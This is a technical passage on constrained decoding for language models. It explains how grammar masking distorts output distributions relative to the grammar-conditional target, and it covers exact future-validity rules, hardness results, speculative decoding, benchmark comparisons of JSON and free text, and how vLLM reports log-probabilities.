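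`billing` may still be wrong, because `technical_support` may be the model's usual name for what the company calls `technical_hardware`. Either way, a developer could easily mistake the 60% for the model's probability of `technical_hardware` among the valid labels.

The distortion compounds in longer outputs. Suppose one reply contains an array of labels for three such emails, and the model treats them independently. Three `technical_hardware` labels in a row then have probability 0.6³ = 0.22 under local masking and 0.0003 under the target. Local masking makes this output 636 times as likely as it should be, compared with 8.6 times for a single label.

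The example also helps to interpret what Reddy and colleagues call the projection tax: the sum of log(1/Z_t) along an output, averaged over the outputs that local masking produces. It equals the KL divergence of q from the raw distribution p. It might look like a measure of distortion, but it combines two different costs:

KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/Z_C) + KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term is the distortion from requiring valid output, which no method that returns only valid outputs can avoid. The second is the extra distortion from masking step by step. In the label example, the tax is about 1.8 nats, of which 0.84 is unavoidable and 0.95 comes from step-by-step masking. If the only unlikely step were the shared opening brace, the tax could be just as high with no extra distortion.

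### Greedy decoding can pick the wrong output

Greedy decoding can also select a valid output that is much less likely under the model than another valid output. In the label example, it chooses `technical` because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and the mask then forces `_hardware`. It returns this label every time, with a raw probability of 0.03. The other valid label, `billing`, has a raw probability of 0.40, which is more than 13 times as high.

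Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and returns the one with the best score, can fix this if it scores them with raw log-probabilities. With two beams, it then compares 0.03 with 0.40 and returns `billing`. If it uses masked log-probabilities instead, it compares 0.60 with 0.40 and makes the same mistake as greedy decoding.

In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that local masking also changes the most likely output of a real model. They computed the target and locally masked distributions exactly for Qwen3-8B, using a schema with 24 valid JSON strings that each combine a web request method with a path. The most likely output was a GET request to a metrics path under the target distribution, with a probability of 55.4%, but a GET request to an API path under local masking, with 62.6%.

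Greedy decoding has a similar weakness even without a grammar, since a likely first token can lead only to unlikely sentences. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that finding the most probable complete output is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every model. A mask adds another source of error because it can remove the continuation that made the first token likely.

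### The exact next-token rule

Sampling one token at a time can reach the target if the probabilities take account of what comes later. Let Φ(s) be the future validity of a prefix s, the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from s, ends with a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next token is v, given that the finished output will be valid, is

p*(v | s) = p(v | s) · Φ(sv) / Φ(s)

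where sv is the prefix with v added. So the exact rule multiplies each raw probability by the future validity of the prefix it would create, and rescales. The denominator needs no separate calculation because it is the sum of the numerators over all tokens: Φ(s) = Σ_v p(v | s) · Φ(sv).

In the label example, the future validity is 0.05 after `technical` and 1 after `billing`. The rule gives `technical` 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and `billing` 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which rescale to 0.07 and 0.93. In the five-digit grammar, future validity is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1, so the first digit should be 0 with probability 1/17. Özgü and colleagues note that no further correction is needed after that step.

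Multiplying the rule's probabilities across all steps shows that it gives the right distribution over complete outputs. Every Φ except the first and last appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator, so it cancels. The last Φ is 1 because the output is complete and valid, and the first is the future validity of the empty prefix, Z_C. The product is therefore p(x) / Z_C.

Park and colleagues call Φ expected future grammaticality and describe local masking as a binary approximation to it. The mask replaces Φ with 0 if no valid output is possible and with 1 if one is, however unlikely. A prefix that the model would validly complete half the time therefore gets the same weight as one that it would validly complete once in a million times.

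Mathematicians call the exact rule a Doob transform. It describes how a random process behaves given how it will end. For example, suppose a gambler starts with $5 and makes fair $1 bets until he has $10 or nothing. He has a 50% chance of winning each bet, but among gamblers who reach $10, 60% won their first bet. A gambler has a 50% chance of reaching $10 from $5 and a 60% chance from $6, so the probability of having won the first bet is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.6. The exact rule for generating valid text works the same way, with the chance that the output will be valid in place of the chance of reaching $10.

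Nie and colleagues construct an example in which the valid outputs are strings of 30 binary digits with at most 15 ones, and the model writes a one with probability 0.7 at every position. Local masking starts with a one 70% of the time, tends to reach 15 ones well before the end, and must then fill the rest with zeros. If the model's distribution is instead conditioned exactly on the limit, the first digit is a one with probability 0.48, because each early one makes it less likely that the model will stay within the limit.

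Future validity also depends on whether the model would stop. *Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) gives an example in which the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4, so local masking returns "ba" 40% of the time. But the model stops after "a" with probability 0.1, and after "b" it writes the required "a" with probability only 0.01. The raw probabilities of the two outputs are therefore 0.06 and 0.004, and the correct share for "ba" is 6%. Similarly, two valid JSON objects have different future validity if the model often adds a comment after one but not the other.

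### When local masking is exact

The masked probability of an allowed token is proportional to p(v | s), and its exact probability is proportional to p(v | s) · Φ(sv). The two are equal if and only if the future validity Φ(sv) is the same for every allowed token with nonzero probability under the model. Alpay and Senturk, and also Nie and colleagues, prove this condition for a single step. For the whole distribution to be exact, the condition must hold at every prefix the decoder can reach. Even a future validity as low as 0.001 cancels in the rescaling if it is the same after every allowed token.

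For a simple enum, a label's masked probability is often close to its grammar-conditional probability. Suppose the labels are `refund`, `billing` and `other`, each is a single token, and the model nearly always closes the quotation mark and finishes the object after any of them. Future validity is then about 1 for all three, so it doesn't distort their relative probabilities. The masked probabilities still don't show how much probability the mask removed at that step. Future validity does cause distortion when one label is also the beginning of a string the model is more likely to write, such as `refund_request`, or when labels share a first token with a likely string outside the schema.

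Nie and colleagues also give an exact formula for the gap at one step. If Φ̄ is the average future validity of the next token under local masking, then

KL(p*_t ‖ q_t) = Σ_v p*_t(v) · log(Φ(sv) / Φ̄)

In the label example, Φ̄ is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43. The divergence is 0.07 × log(0.05 / 0.43) + 0.93 × log(1 / 0.43), or about 0.63 nats. The divergence over complete outputs is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over outputs from the target. Here all of it arises at the choice between `technical` and `billing`, where the retained mass is 1, so the mask removes nothing. The next step has a retained mass of only 0.05 but adds no divergence, because both rules give `_hardware` probability 1. A program that looks for low retained mass will therefore flag the token after the choice that caused the problem.

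Alpay and Senturk give a bound that requires less information. If the highest future validity among the allowed tokens is Γ times the lowest, the divergence KL(q_t ‖ p*_t) is at most log Γ. With future validities of 0.90 and 0.99, Γ is 1.1 and the divergence can't exceed 0.10. In the label example, Γ is 20 and the bound is 3.0, but the actual divergence is 0.95. A small Γ therefore guarantees little distortion at that step, but the distortion can also be small when Γ is large, since the tokens with the highest or lowest future validity may have almost no probability.

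A limit on output length makes the condition harder to meet. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that ordinary masks, including those of Outlines, XGrammar and OpenAI's interface, allow a token if some valid completion of any length exists. A decoder can therefore keep opening braces until it has too few tokens left to close them. The future validity within the limit is then zero, but the mask still treats it as 1, and the server returns an unfinished object. They propose a stricter mask that allows a token only if a valid output can still fit within the limit. This guarantees a complete output, but it is still a yes-or-no test, so it doesn't remove the bias among outputs that fit.

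### Why nobody computes future validity exactly

Exact future validity is easy to compute for the email labels. A program can score both labels with the unconstrained model, then divide each probability by their sum. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON schemas with up to 2,000 valid strings by arranging the strings in a tree of 4,232 token prefixes and working backwards from the ends. But a schema with a free-text field has too many valid outputs to list, and no shortcut works for every grammar and model.

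Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars. The class #P consists of problems about counting solutions, such as the number of ways to make a logical formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for one. The proof uses a simple model that picks every symbol uniformly at random. The future validity of a first symbol y is then the number of valid strings of length n that start with y, divided by the number of all possible continuations. Computing this for every y would therefore give the total number of strings of length n in the grammar, and counting those strings is a known #P-complete problem.

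This difficulty arises when a grammar is ambiguous, meaning that it can build the same string in more than one way. Amarilli, Monet and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Language Membership for Probabilistic Words*, study random strings whose letters are independent. If the grammar is unambiguous, each valid string has exactly one parse tree, so an efficient algorithm can find the total probability of the valid strings by summing over parse trees. With an ambiguous grammar, that sum counts some strings several times, and the problem can be #P-hard even when the valid strings are just the union of two unambiguous languages. This hardness applies only to exact values. Meel and de Colnet (2026), in *#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS*, give the first polynomial-time algorithm that works for every context-free grammar and approximates the number of strings of a given length to any chosen relative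 accuracy with high probability.

Standard JSON has an unambiguous grammar, so the larger obstacle to computing exact probabilities is usually the language model itself. Its next-token probabilities can depend on every earlier token, so two prefixes in the same parser state can have very different probabilities for the text that follows. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the probability that a text of fixed length ends in the word "love". Computing it exactly requires summing the probabilities of all texts that end that way. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and ten free positions, there are about 10^51 of them.

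Pachet and Roy show that even a trivial constraint can make probabilities hard to compute. They require only that the output end after exactly L tokens, which a finite-state machine can check. They construct a model that writes random bits and treats them as the true and false values of a logical formula's variables. The model stops there if these values make the formula true, and otherwise writes one more symbol before stopping. The probability that the output has the shorter length is the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it requires counting those assignments.

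Nobody would train such a model, and real language models are presumably more regular. The result rules out a general method, but it doesn't establish how hard the calculation is for a typical schema and a typical model. If the model has little memory, the calculation can be very fast. In the example with at most 15 ones, there are 614 million valid strings, but future validity depends only on the position and the number of ones so far. Nie and colleagues needed 496 states and less than a millisecond to compute every value. For a real model and an open-ended schema, the practical approach is to estimate future validity, either from samples or with a smaller model that predicts it.

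### Speculative decoding keeps the distortion

Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up generation, and people often describe it as lossless. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. The server accepts a proposed token v with probability min(1, p(v) / d(v)), where p(v) is the token's probability under the large model and d(v) is its probability under the draft model. At the first rejection, the server discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − d, rescaled to sum to 1.

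This procedure reproduces the large model's distribution exactly. The probability that token v is proposed and accepted is min(d(v), p(v)). If p(v) is larger than d(v), the replacement draws supply the missing p(v) − d(v), so the total probability of v is always p(v). A bad draft model slows generation but doesn't change the output distribution.

With a grammar, the server masks and rescales both models' probabilities before comparing them. Suppose the draft model's masked probabilities in the label example are 0.8 for `technical` and 0.2 for `billing`, and the large model's are 0.6 and 0.4. The server accepts a proposed `technical` with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so `technical` comes out 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. It always accepts a proposed `billing` and replaces every rejected `technical` with `billing`, so `billing` comes out 0.2 + 0.2 = 40% of the time. At the next token, both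 masked models give `_hardware` probability 1, so the server always accepts it, even though the large model gave it a probability of only 0.05 before masking.

Nie and colleagues prove that any speculative decoder samples from q, the distribution of local masking, if it uses the grammar only through the token mask, follows the standard acceptance rule, and restores the correct parser state after a rejection. "Lossless" therefore means that the decoder preserves the target distribution the server supplies, which here is the masked one. In 33 experiments with four model families, on nested brackets and simple patterns, the output distribution was within a total variation distance of 0.007 of q.

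The same property lets the server correct the distortion by multiplying the large model's probabilities by exact future validity before comparing them with the draft. The unchanged acceptance rule then samples from the grammar-conditional distribution. On four JSON schemas with 3 to 24 valid strings, this brought Qwen3-8B's outputs within 0.0052 of the target. The correction requires the standard acceptance rule. In a test with a different draft model, Nie and colleagues first accepted a proposed token only when it matched an independent draw from the target, which favoured tokens that the draft model preferred. Under that rule, outputs were 0.088 from the target on average even with exact future validity, and switching to the standard rule reduced this to 0.017.

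## How large the distortion is and whether it harms answers

Nie and colleagues calculated the exact distance between local masking and the grammar-conditional distribution for Qwen3-8B on five small JSON schemas. A total variation distance of 0.2 means local masking puts a fifth of the probability on the wrong outputs.

| Schema | Valid strings | Distance | Example of a shift from the target to local masking |
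|---|---|---|---|
| status | 3 | 0.188 | "error" rises from 9% to 27% |
| type and value | 4 | 0.421 | type b rises from 1.7% to 43.8% |
| action and target | 18 | 0.174 | probability shifts across the fields |
| method and path | 24 | 0.681 | a different string becomes the most likely |
| flag and code | 2,000 | 0.244 | "true" with code 000 rises from 1.0% to 12.1% |

The number of valid strings does not predict the distance well. In the type-and-value schema, one choice accounts for the whole distance, since type b gains 42 percentage points. The distance also depends on the wording of the prompt. Across three prompts on the four smaller schemas, it averaged 0.405 and was never below 0.119.

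The largest distance for Qwen3-8B is 0.996, estimated from 5,000 samples of balanced brackets at most 16 characters long and nested at most three deep. A later exact calculation gave 0.99995. In that calculation, the model assigned all 988 valid strings a combined probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, nearly all of it on the empty string. Sampling from the grammar-conditional distribution therefore almost always produces the empty string, while local masking produces brackets. A user who asked for brackets would presumably prefer the masked output, despite the large distance.

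Park and colleagues illustrate the distortion with one prompt and one model, where compliance with the request for a string ending in 1 fell from 90% without a mask to 30% with one. The trap at 00000 explains only part of that drop. The decoder starts with 0 about half the time, so up to half of the strings could still end in 1. The rest of the drop probably occurs because the prompt doesn't include the five-digit requirement, so the model can't predict that the fifth digit will be the last.

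### What makes the gap large or small

If decoding always finishes, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most 1 − Z_C, where Z_C is the overall valid mass. Both distributions divide the raw probability of a valid output by a number no greater than 1, so both give every valid output at least its raw probability. They therefore overlap by at least Z_C. In the example with the labels `billing` and `technical_hardware`, the limit is 0.57 and the actual distance is 0.53.

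The distance can't exceed the share of unconstrained outputs that the grammar would reject. If a model follows the schema unaided 99% of the time, the distance is at most 0.01. A distance of 0.681 means that at least 68% of Qwen3-8B's unconstrained outputs were not among the 24 permitted strings. The distance can be far below the limit, for instance when the model's only error is adding introductory text before the JSON.

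Showing the model the schema is therefore the most useful thing a developer can do. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a schema in the prompt without enforcing it. On 5,000 questions about text passages, the share of valid replies ranged from 85.8% to 99.97% across models, with a median of 97.5%. Enforcing the schema could therefore cause little distortion in most of these models, as long as the grammar engine accepts everything the validator does. An engine that requires a certain key order or compact spacing can reject many replies that a validator would accept.

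Labels that the model would rarely write widen the gap, as `technical_hardware` did. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to classify film reviews as Positive or Negative. A mask that allowed only those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but one that allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good" and "Disappointing", lowered it by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The prompt still asked for Positive or Negative, so the second mask forced the models to answer in words the prompt hadn't requested.

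Recursion and length limits also widen the gap, since every opening bracket needs a closing one within the limit. Nie and colleagues show this with a toy language model that favours opening brackets. Local masking produced longer and more deeply nested strings than the target distribution, with an average length of 5.85 against 2.77. The distance was 0.418, compared with 0.996 for Qwen3-8B on the same bracket grammar. Because the models differ, the lower figure is not evidence that the problem is milder in practice.

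Permissive patterns cause less distortion. Nie and colleagues describe the gap as small for strings of one or more a's followed by one or more b's, but give no figure. A simple grammar can still produce a large gap. A finite-state machine can enforce the limit on ones in a binary string, but the distance ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 across eight versions of that example with an artificial model.

### JSON and free text compared

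Constrained decoding can stray far from the grammar-conditional distribution without making answers worse, because that distribution reflects what the model would write, and the model may be wrong. Measuring harm requires tasks with known answers. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, used such tasks to compare free-text replies with JSON enforced by the Outlines library on 11 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

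In SQuAD, a model answers questions about a passage, and a reply counts as correct if it contains the right phrase. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding certain punctuation. The table gives the percentage of correct replies on SQuAD and the percentage of instructions followed under IFEval's strict criterion.

| Model | SQuAD, free text | SQuAD, JSON | IFEval, free text | IFEval, JSON |
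|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B base | 42.5 | 59.6 | 3.2 | 28.7 |
| DeepSeek base | 75.9 | 53.3 | 29.9 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder base | 75.4 | 58.1 | 16.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral 7B base | 64.7 | 71.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| OLMo 7B base | 72.0 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 75.1 | 72.7 | 84.1 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek chat | 68.2 | 56.9 | 47.4 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder instruct | 67.6 | 57.2 | 39.2 | 30.7 |
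| Mistral 7B instruct | 81.1 | 73.7 | 60.0 | 44.2 |
| OLMo 7B instruct | 59.4 | 50.6 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Phi-3 instruct | 72.8 | 63.2 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

All six instruction-tuned models scored lower in JSON on both tests. Schall and de Melo also conclude that base models often benefit from the constraint, but their results are weak evidence for this. Only two of the five base models improved on each test, and OLMo's SQuAD score nearly halved.

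Both tests also favour free text to some extent. On SQuAD, a longer reply has more chances to contain the right phrase, although a limit of 64 tokens reduces this advantage. IFEval's instructions often concern the form of a reply, so a JSON wrapper may conflict with them. On FActScore, which measures the share of correct facts in short biographies, five of the six tuned models instead scored higher in JSON. Llama 8B instruct, for example, rose from 36.4% to 46.7%, although it stated fewer than half as many facts.

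Schall and de Melo attribute the losses to the constraint forcing models into less confident choices. They took the SQuAD questions that a model answered correctly in free text but wrongly in JSON, and compared the probability of the first answer token in the two replies. They report significantly lower probabilities under the constraint. However, if the values on their chart follow the order of its legend, they are lower for only seven of the 11 models and higher for the other four. The averages are 72% with the constraint and 74% without.

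The choice of questions also biases the comparison. Models tend to be less sure of the answers they get wrong, so we would expect lower confidence in the JSON replies even if the mask didn't affect it. Questions that a model got right only in JSON might show the opposite pattern, but the comparison leaves them out.

A larger problem is that the main experiment changed the prompt as well as the decoder. Schall and de Melo chose prompts separately for each combination of model, task and decoding method, and they did not test the JSON prompts without a mask. They tested the opposite combination, a mask with the free-text prompt. Mistral 7B base then got 4.6% of SQuAD questions right, against 71.5% when the prompt described the JSON. Among the tuned models, OLMo fell from 50.6% to 17.4%, but Phi-3 rose from 63.2% to 70.0%. The prompt matters a lot for some models, so we can't tell from the drop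 between free text and JSON how much damage the mask did.

### A proof that masking does no harm

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower accuracy under three conditions. The prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer must be the same with and without the mask. The correct answer must be a valid output. An unconstrained reply that breaks the format must count as wrong, even if a person could find the right answer in it.

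Given these premises, local masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer, because it divides the raw probability by a number no greater than 1. The probability rises if the mask removes any probability at any step on the way to the correct answer. Under greedy decoding, a reply that is correct without the mask stays the same with it, because every token in the reply is valid.

The label example satisfies these premises, so we can use it to see how much the theorem promises. Suppose the correct label is `billing`.

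| Method | Correct | Wrong but valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, one attempt | 40% | 3% | 57% |
| Local masking | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Unconstrained, retry until valid | 93% | 7% | 0% |

The theorem holds, because masking leaves the chance of a correct label at 40%. But the division that keeps the correct label's probability from falling also raises the probability of valid wrong labels, here from 3% to 60%. Without the mask, the company's software would detect most of the failures and could retry or pass the email to a member of staff, whereas with the mask it files those emails under `technical_hardware`. If `technical_hardware` is the correct label, masking looks much better, with 60% correct against 3% for a single unconstrained attempt and 7% for retrying.

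The theorem compares masking with a system that makes one attempt and gets nothing from an invalid reply. It doesn't show that masking is better than retrying or that a valid answer is more likely to be right. It also doesn't cover schemas that put the reasoning inside the JSON, where the mask can change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues treat that case separately and conclude that masking can help or hurt.

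### Separating the prompt, the mask and the reasoning

Requiring JSON can change an answer in three ways. The prompt specifies a different kind of reply, the mask blocks tokens, and the schema may leave no room to reason before answering. Researchers often change two or three of these at once and attribute the whole difference to constrained decoding.

Nguyen and colleagues isolated the mask's effect by keeping the prompt fixed. They tested ten models on tasks that included GSM8K and joining the last letters of four names. In one setting, each model reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. On the last-letter task, a mask that enforced only the JSON format changed accuracy by 1.2 points or less for nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3.5-2B, whose accuracy rose from 50.1% to 63.0%. It often failed to produce usable JSON without the mask, and on a version of the task with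 eight names, about a third of its replies did not parse.

Masks that also restricted the content of the answer produced much larger gains. When the mask required exactly four letters, Llama 3 8B's score rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. In one case, a model's reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". The mask led it to write "oyaa" instead. The benefit is real, but it comes from giving the decoder information about the correct answer, so it is little evidence of how enforcing JSON affects answers in general.

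Some of the other gains depend on strict scoring. When the whole reply had to be JSON, constrained decoding raised Gemma 2 9B's score on GSM8K from 0% to 86.7%, because only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies parsed. Nguyen and colleagues count JSON inside a Markdown code fence as a failure, although many programs remove the fence. Qwen3.5-9B, whose unconstrained replies already parsed 98.2% of the time, improved only from 91.2% to 91.9%.

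The same experiments show that asking for JSON can greatly reduce accuracy even without a mask. On the eight-name task, with no mask, SmolLM3-3B returned parseable JSON 97.6% of the time when the prompt asked for its reasoning and answer in one object, but none of its answers were correct. When it could reason in plain text and add the JSON at the end, it got 14.4% right. Enforcing the JSON format changed neither score, so at least for this model, the difference in accuracy came from the layout the prompt asked for.

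Schall and de Melo compared the likelihoods of MMLU answer options with and without a JSON prefix before the answer. Most models' scores barely moved, but Llama 8B instruct's fell from 54.4% to 41.0% with the prefix. The options were the same in both conditions, so masking can't explain the drop.

Singh and colleagues also kept the prompt fixed in a small test with 115 meeting transcripts. Adding the provider's schema enforcement changed the share of correct values as follows.

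| Model | Correct values, prompt only | Correct values, enforced | Valid replies, prompt only | Valid replies, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 86.9% | 80.8% |

Invalid replies score zero here, so a change in validity also changes the accuracy figure. Dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid replies gives the accuracy among valid replies. With enforcement, this stays at about 28% in the first comparison, falls from about 25% to 24% in the second, and stays at about 21% in the third. Enforcement therefore seems to have had almost no effect on the accuracy of the values. Unexpectedly, it made fewer of GPT-5.4's replies valid, but some may have reached the 2,048-token limit before the object was complete.

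Small models have more to gain from constrained decoding because they break the format more often. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks with greedy decoding. The XGrammar engine raised the content accuracy of four models, including Llama 3.2 1B, which rose from 77% to 99%. The fifth already had a perfect score. Many of the repaired errors were simple, such as a price written as text instead of a number.

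Masking could not correct mistakes in the task that the schema allowed. When a request needed both a web search and an email, Qwen3 0.6B called only the search function, with or without the mask. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under the mask but filled the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", which still earned full marks because the required field was present.

### Room to reason

Leaving out the reasoning can affect answers more than the mask does. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared several interfaces on four small models, with 20 examples for each type of task. A schema with only an answer field produced 26.8% correct answers. Adding a field for a short rationale raised this to 36.5%, and letting the model solve the task first and format the answer afterwards raised it to 40.7%. At least 97.8% of the replies were valid in all three cases, so the gains did not come from fixing broken JSON.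 The sample is small, but the result fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that small models often do better when they reason outside the JSON.

A reasoning field doesn't always help. Schall and de Melo added a thinking field before the answer on SQuAD, and all 11 models did worse. Phi-3's score fell from 63.2% to 36.8%. SQuAD answers are phrases from a passage, so they require little reasoning. If the 64-token limit also applied in this test, the reasoning could have used up the tokens needed for the answer.

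In Ray's main experiment, the measured accuracy loss from a schema that leaves no room for reasoning depends heavily on the scoring rule. Across three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, enforcing an answer-only schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%, counting correct answers inside broken JSON. Counting correct answers only when the JSON is valid, accuracy fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap. The share of replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A company that monitors only validity would see a clear improvement, even though most of the formerly broken replies would now enter its system as wrong answers.

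### Masks that reject correct answers

The largest loss Ray reports was on calendar requests, where Qwen2.5 1.5B had to produce a function call with the date, time, duration and other details of a meeting. Across 200 requests, 91.5% of the calls were correct when the model was only prompted to write JSON, and 48.0% were correct when the decoder enforced the schema. Every reply was valid in both conditions.

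A mask that allows everything the validator accepts can't cause such a loss by itself. Local masking only moves probability away from invalid outputs, and the model produced none in 200 attempts, so with the same prompt the results should have been almost identical. Something else must have differed, such as the prompt, the key order or the spacing the engine enforced. Ray did not isolate the cause. In 102 of the 104 failures, the only error was the duration, for example 180 minutes instead of 30, which looks more like a fault in how one field was handled than a general loss of ability.

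Code generation provides clearer evidence of harm from faulty masks. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a decoder that enforces TypeScript's syntax and type rules. The decoder supports only part of the language, so it blocks many correct programs, such as those that use a function before defining it (a forward reference).

On the HumanEval benchmark of 159 programming problems, unconstrained decoding passed more tests than constrained decoding in nearly every comparison, across six models and three temperatures. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Gemma 2 2B's score fell from 35.7% to 32.0%. Some constrained attempts also ran out of time or tokens, which almost never happened without the constraint. Biagiola and colleagues explain that blocking a natural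 continuation pushes the model into text it would hardly ever write, where it may repeat itself and never finish the program.

They then varied how much of the language a syntax mask covered. With a complete mask, constrained decoding beat unconstrained decoding by between 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model. With incomplete masks, the number of correct programs was up to 97% lower than with the complete mask. This agrees with the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, which applies only when the constraint allows the correct answer. An incomplete mask can violate this condition by blocking correct programs. Similarly, a mask without bridge tokens can block the token sequence that the model would normally use for a correct answer.

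Fine-tuning can reduce the damage when a complete mask isn't available. Biagiola and colleagues trained models on programs that the incomplete decoder accepts, to lower the probability the models give to code it blocks. Timeouts fell by 53% to 73%, and cases of running out of tokens by 74% to 94%. The gap in correctness between constrained and unconstrained decoding narrowed and in some cases disappeared.

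## Which log-probability a serving system reports

Two servers running the same model with the same schema can report different log-probabilities for the same token, because a server can record the value at three points. It can record the raw log-probability right after the forward pass (the network's computation of the logits), the masked log-probability after applying the mask, or the log-probability after also applying sampling settings such as temperature and top-p. TheServer divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Top-p keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a set level, and then rescales their probabilities.

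The three readings below use the email sorter's logits again (3.0 for `refund`, 2.0 for `billing`, 0.0 for `other` and 2.5 for the forbidden `Refund`), with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.95.

| | After the forward pass | After the mask | After temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund` | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| `billing` | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| `other` | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 |
| `Refund` | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
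| log-probability of `refund` | −0.71 | −0.35 | −0.13 |

If the developer lowers top-p to 0.8, only `refund` remains, because its 0.88 exceeds that level. The third reading then becomes 100%, and a company with a 90% threshold would automatically file the email under a label whose raw probability was 49%. Developers usually choose temperature and top-p to control how varied the text is, so they may not expect these settings to change a confidence score.

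### What "raw" means in vLLM

The vLLM user guide lists four modes that an operator can choose from when starting the server: `raw_logprobs` (the default), `raw_logits`, `processed_logprobs` and `processed_logits`. It defines raw values as those from before any logit processor, such as one that bans certain words, and processed values as those from after all processors, including temperature and top-p. Pull request 22387 gave the processed modes this meaning. In it, a vLLM developer explained that reinforcement learning software may need the final log-probabilities.

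vLLM's previous engine, V0, reported values from after penalties and temperature, so the default changed with V1. *vLLM V0 to V1* describes what this did to PipelineRL, a reinforcement learning system that expected log-probabilities from the distribution the server samples from. After the upgrade, the log-probabilities were off by a clear average amount until the developers switched to `processed_logprobs`.

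The source code of vLLM's original V1 model runner, the component that runs the network and passes on its logits, shows that raw log-probabilities include the effect of the grammar mask. The guide's definitions don't mention grammar masks, so a reader would probably expect raw values to exclude it. The runner applies the mask to the logits and then hands them to the sampler. The sampler computes raw log-probabilities as its first step, but by then the forbidden tokens are already at minus infinity. The "raw" log-probability of `refund` is therefore −0.35, the masked value, and none of the four modes returns −0.71.

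AWS Neuron's *Structured Outputs and Tool Calling*, a design document for running vLLM on Amazon's own chips, describes the same order for standard vLLM on graphics processors, with the forward pass first, then the mask, then the sampler. On Amazon's chips, the mask and the sampler run on the device, which returns only the IDs of the chosen tokens, so there is no log-probability to report.

It is unclear whether vLLM's current default runner behaves the same way. According to the release notes for *v0.29.0*, the rewritten Model Runner V2 is now the default for all models, with the old runner kept for a few models on AMD hardware and for features the new one lacks. The new runner's masking function also writes minus infinity directly into the logits, so log-probabilities computed from them afterwards are masked. But that function doesn't show whether the runner computes log-probabilities before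 or after calling it. *Model Runner V2*, vLLM's announcement of the rewrite, says the runner finds the largest logits first and computes log-probabilities only for those, which it could do before or after masking. Masked values seem more likely, since reporting unmasked ones would take a separate calculation or a copy of the logits from before masking, but this is worth testing on a recent version.

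In the original runner, a request can supply a list of allowed token IDs instead of a grammar. The sampler applies this list, unlike a grammar, after computing the raw log-probabilities. Suppose model A from the yes-or-no example has to answer with one token, and the prompt already contains the JSON up to the opening quotation mark. The server reports 67% for "yes" with a grammar and 6% with a list containing only the tokens for "yes" and "no", although the two requests produce "yes" equally often.

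### A test with two absurd labels

Anyone can find out where a server reads its log-probabilities without looking at the code:

1. Ask a question with an obvious answer, such as the capital of France, and enforce a schema whose only permitted answers are `zebra` and `trombone`. Don't mention either word in the prompt.
2. Set the temperature to 1, turn off top-p and similar filters, and request as many alternative tokens per position as the service allows.
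3. At the first token of the answer, add up the probabilities of all listed tokens that can begin either word, including fragments such as `z` or `tr`.

Suppose a grammar allows only `zebra` and `trombone`, to which the model gives raw probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.00001, with almost all the rest going to `Paris`. A server that reads the probabilities before applying the mask reports those raw values, which sum to 0.00003, and includes `Paris` in its list of alternatives. A server that reads them after applying the mask reports about 0.67 for `zebra` and 0.33 for `trombone`, which sum to 1.

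A sum near 1 doesn't quite prove that the values are masked, because a service may add the schema to the prompt without showing the user, and a model prompted with the two permitted words may give them a high raw probability. The list of alternatives settles the question in most cases. If it includes a forbidden token with a probability above zero, the server took the values before applying the mask. If it contains only tokens that the schema allows, and their probabilities sum to 1, the values are masked.

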